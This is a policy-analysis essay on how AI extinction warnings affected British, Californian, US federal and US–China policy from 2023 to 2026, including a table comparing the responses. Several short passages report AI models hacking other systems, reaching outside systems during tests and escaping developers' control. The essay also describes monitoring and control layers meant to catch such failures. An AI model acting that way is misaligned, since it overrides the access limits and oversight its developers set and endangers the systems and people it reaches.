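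The British government's AI summit of 2023 is the best documented case of extinction warnings influencing a government's agenda. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Six days later all three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and on 7 June Sunak's government announced the summit. In a speech that October he quoted the statement word for word. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people didn't need to lose sleep over it.

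Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit. He wanted Britain to become a centre of the AI industry, and in April he had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. He might well have held an AI summit without the statement, but the warnings probably explain why so much of it was about catastrophe.

At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They mentioned problems of control but not extinction, and the declaration created no legal duties. At Britain's request, six leading AI companies published descriptions of how they assess and reduce risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, though it had no legal power to demand them.

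Three months later, in a February 2024 report on large language models, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Its chair, Tina Stowell, warned against missing AI's benefits out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks". The committee had officially endorsed the distraction hypothesis, but the effect on policy is hard to find. The government kept the institute, though it renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more stress on crime and national security. By then another party was in power and the American government had just attacked talk of AI safety at a summit in Paris, which explains the new name better than the committee's report does.

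### California's two bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill was co-sponsored by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation that had written the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

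Opponents attacked the fear behind the bill as well as its contents. LeCun complained that it rested on an "illusion" of existential risk that a few delusional think tanks were promoting. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation and discrimination. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

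Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Earlier that month he had drawn the same contrast as Lofgren between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, which suggests that the argument reached him. But in his veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Technology companies and senior Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, were also pressing him. The "science fiction" argument may have helped defeat the bill, but that pressure could have been enough without it.

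Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended making companies disclose more about their models, and a year to the day after his veto Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. Under this law the largest developers must:

- publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and follow it;
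- report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- protect employees who report dangers.

A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen. The threshold is far below extinction, so a legislator could vote for the law without believing that AI might kill everyone.

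SB 53 is the strongest evidence that extinction warnings have changed American law. People who fear extinction worked on its predecessor, the same senator sponsored both bills, and no other pressure explains why the first one existed, though SB 53 does not contain the word "extinction". In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law sponsored by Alex Bores, whom the industry's super PAC then tried to defeat.

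### Washington, from Biden's order to "hand-wringing"

President Biden signed his order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies developing the most powerful models to notify the government when they trained one and to share the results of all their red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order's definition of these models included ones that could evade human control through deception, which is close to the language used by people who warn of extinction.

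Several things could have put it there. The order built on promises that Biden's staff obtained in July 2023. Seven companies agreed then to let outside experts examine their products and to share information, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, also told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

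The order's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month his vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Biden's administration had announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. In June 2025 Trump's government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sacks made his remark about "Doomer narratives" that August.

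Trump would almost certainly have revoked Biden's order setting federal AI safety rules even if nobody had ridiculed the warnings. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal it, and it was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he revoked on the same day. The turn against safety language changed less in practice than the speeches suggested, because CAISI kept testing models for what officials now called "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

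### Testing models before the panic

By spring 2026 the federal government was becoming more interested in such tests. In May, new agreements with AI companies allowed CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre's director, Chris Fall, spoke of AI's "national security implications". He had taken over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

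In early June Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine advanced models before release. That week OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes all three. Later that month the government went much further and put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before letting them return, as Fortune (2026) reported. An October analysis in Lawfare argued that the United States now has a licensing system for AI in practice, even though Trump's order disclaims one.

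The White House finished its testing framework in August but would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't check whether the framework covers loss of control or only hacking and weapons.

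All this happened before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have caused it. Older warnings may have had an indirect effect, because the centre that tests the models began as a safety institute in the week of the Bletchley summit. But officials justified the tests on national security grounds, and a government would have reasons to examine a model that could break into its computers even if nobody had warned of extinction.

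### The July letter

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Lichtenberg reported. None of the measures above provided that support.

The employees were asking for the ability to slow AI down, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown because it doesn't commit anyone to using that ability. Building it would still take a good deal of work. A government would have to know who was training large models, be able to check that they had stopped when they said so, and have some assurance that other countries were not racing ahead.

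By early December no public federal measure had created such a tool. The letter came too late to explain Trump's June order. It also can't be the origin of Amodei, Altman and Musk's September calls for companies to slow down, since OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a paper in June calling for a global slowdown. Officials may have read the letter and begun unannounced work, but so far it is better evidence of what lab employees think than of any effect on policy.

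### Senators and British politicians after Coxon

Politicians reacted to Coxon's resignation much faster than they had to earlier warnings. Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani reported. In Britain, according to Lichtenberg, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

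These statements easily pass the tests of language, citation and timing, because the politicians were responding to Coxon by name or within hours of the news. It is less clear how much they had changed their minds. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, and in 2025 he had demanded a halt to new data centres, so he was mostly restating his position. Cruz, by contrast, led an attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, so he gains little from sounding frightened of the technology. But saying "scary as hell" doesn't commit him to any policy, and his votes will better show whether his position has changed.

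The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) goes further and credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which it says a decade of hearings had not achieved. This overstates Coxon's role in bringing the parties together, because Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a joint bill in September 2025, almost a year before he resigned. Their bill would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before releasing them. Officials would also have to advise Congress on whether AI could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, a danger that few official American texts name so plainly.

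### "I am the Hoax Buster"

On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes them at length. He wrote that it was a hoax to think AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" while robots invaded cities and wiped everyone out. He compared the fear to "the Global Warming Scam" and to the investigation of his links with Russia. He said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ. He also denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

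Trump also argued that the United States must not lose the AI race to China. This is a reason to oppose a slowdown, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. A country can race towards something that kills the winner, and Coxon accused the labs of doing this.

Two days later, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Supporting this claim would require messages or payments showing that someone else had planned Coxon's departure. The speed with which advocacy groups shared his thread is not enough, because advance notice would explain it just as well.

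Trump and Sacks both dismissed the warnings, but their claims about regulation conflict. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right, the companies have no selfish reason to ask for regulation, and Sacks's explanation of their motives is wrong.

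More than a dozen Republican members of Congress told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) quotes several of them. Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax," and advised anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and others had seen. Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, House members who usually side with Trump, also disagreed with him.

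Most of these Republicans did not say that AI might kill everyone. Senator John Kennedy came closest when he described "The Terminator risk", that AI could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. The others may have been thinking of hacking or lost jobs. Cramer's remark was about popularity, and elections were seven weeks away.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, used this ambiguity to defend Trump. He said the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", and blamed the media for stirring up fears of a catastrophe before the vote. Trump's best-known post supports that narrower reading, because the hoax it describes is a machine takeover, but his other posts don't, because in them he rejected any guardrail other than himself.

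The response abroad was also mostly statements and planned meetings. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said AI posed "unprecedented risks" and urged governments and companies to act. A French diplomatic source said the Security Council would meet about AI the following week, and King Charles planned to host AI companies in Scotland. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also published a warning, but his was about foreign powers using AI against China, and he singled out the hacking abilities of two American models.

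### The White House accord

In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) expected Trump's position to set him against both Congress and the heads of the industry. But on 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump met those executives at the White House to sign a safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

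According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
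2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance presented the accord as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

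If companies keep to it, the accord could still do some good. A board committee that hears directly from outside auditors is harder for executives to ignore than a worried employee. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The second, third and fourth layers are meant to address that kind of failure. But a company that ignores its auditors breaks only a promise, and none of the four layers would slow development.

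Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's name for AI, though the title sounds like a response to people who fear superintelligence. The accord's contents fit the events of the summer much better than they fit Coxon's warning. The rule against hacking follows disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons were already on CAISI's list in 2025. The term "alignment" does come from the people who fear extinction, but by 2026 every company that signed was using it routinely.

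On the second question, Trump is unlikely to have given extinction as his reason for signing, since he had called it a hoax two weeks earlier. The signing came three weeks after Coxon's thread, so the thread could have prompted it, but the approaching elections and the hacking incidents could also explain the timing. The panic may have made a public ceremony more attractive to Trump and to the companies, all of which had reasons to calm people down. It would help to know when officials began drafting the text. If they started in August, after the escapes, Coxon affected at most the date of the signing.

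The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president, which implied that nothing more remained to be done. Amodei's description is more accurate, because the companies had made similar promises before. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, including one on outside scrutiny. The accord goes further by adding the internal checking team and the board committee, but both agreements rely on the companies to keep their word.

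Government oversight may have become less independent. CAISI has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office at officials' request, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If the White House can influence the tests, a reassuring result will be less trustworthy.

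### Talks with China

Many people who fear extinction think a slowdown would fail unless China joined it. Coxon had hoped to prevent a global race, and in October a campaign called Team Human began demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported on 29 September that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. Axios reported that they would also set up a channel for AI incidents.

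Such a channel could be useful even if neither side slows down. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an act of war. That would reduce the risk of conflict but would not stop either country from building a superintelligence. Within days of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

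The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

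The US and Chinese governments were discussing "human control" before September's panic, although the phrase is close to the language of the extinction warnings. In November 2024, almost two years before most people had heard of Coxon, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The warnings may have moved AI higher up the agenda in Shenzhen, but fear of each other's weapons would also explain why both sides raised it.

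### Talk and law

The table compares the main responses since 2023 by legal force and by how close they come to the subject of extinction.

| Response | Date | Legal force | Closest it comes to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | None | "Catastrophic" harm and problems of control |
| Biden's order | October 2023 | Binding until January 2025 | Models that evade human control |
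| California's SB 1047 | 2024 | Never took effect | Mass casualties |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Binding on large developers | Over 50 casualties; models that evade control |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | September 2025 | None unless Congress passes it | Threats to humanity's existence |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | Binding for some weeks | Security |
| Federal testing framework | August 2026 | Voluntary | Unknown, because the text is secret |
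| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Promised in September 2026 | None unless Congress passes it | Superintelligence itself |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None | Alignment, biological and chemical threats |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | None | Incidents involving AI |

Every binding measure in the table is older than Coxon's warning. Official texts with more legal force also tend not to use the word "extinction". The bills that name the danger most directly have not passed, and SB 53, which did, is about much smaller disasters. This fits the research on parliaments, which found that heavy news coverage affects speeches and questions more than laws.

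Congress could have acted on AI that autumn if its leaders had wanted to. In the same week as the "hoax" posts, the House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs, then adjourned until after the elections. Over the summer, two governors from opposing parties who had both welcomed data centres, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had moved to pause or restrict them. Neither governor's decision depended on a belief about superintelligence. Officials may act faster on a local grievance with an obvious culprit than on a threat to the whole species.

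The lack of a federal law by early December 2026 is weak evidence that the September panic will have no legal effect, because three months is a short time to pass a law. Newsom signed SB 53 twenty-eight months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and only after one failed attempt.

The November elections may have made legislation more likely. The Center for AI Safety reported that the results favoured candidates who back AI regulation, but it campaigns for such rules and so has a reason to read the results that way. Candidates can also support regulation for reasons other than extinction, such as children's chatbots or power bills. AI companies also face lawsuits over incidents in which they lost control of their models. A court could order them to pay damages under existing law without ruling on the risk of extinction. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill will lapse if Congress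 has not passed it by 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.
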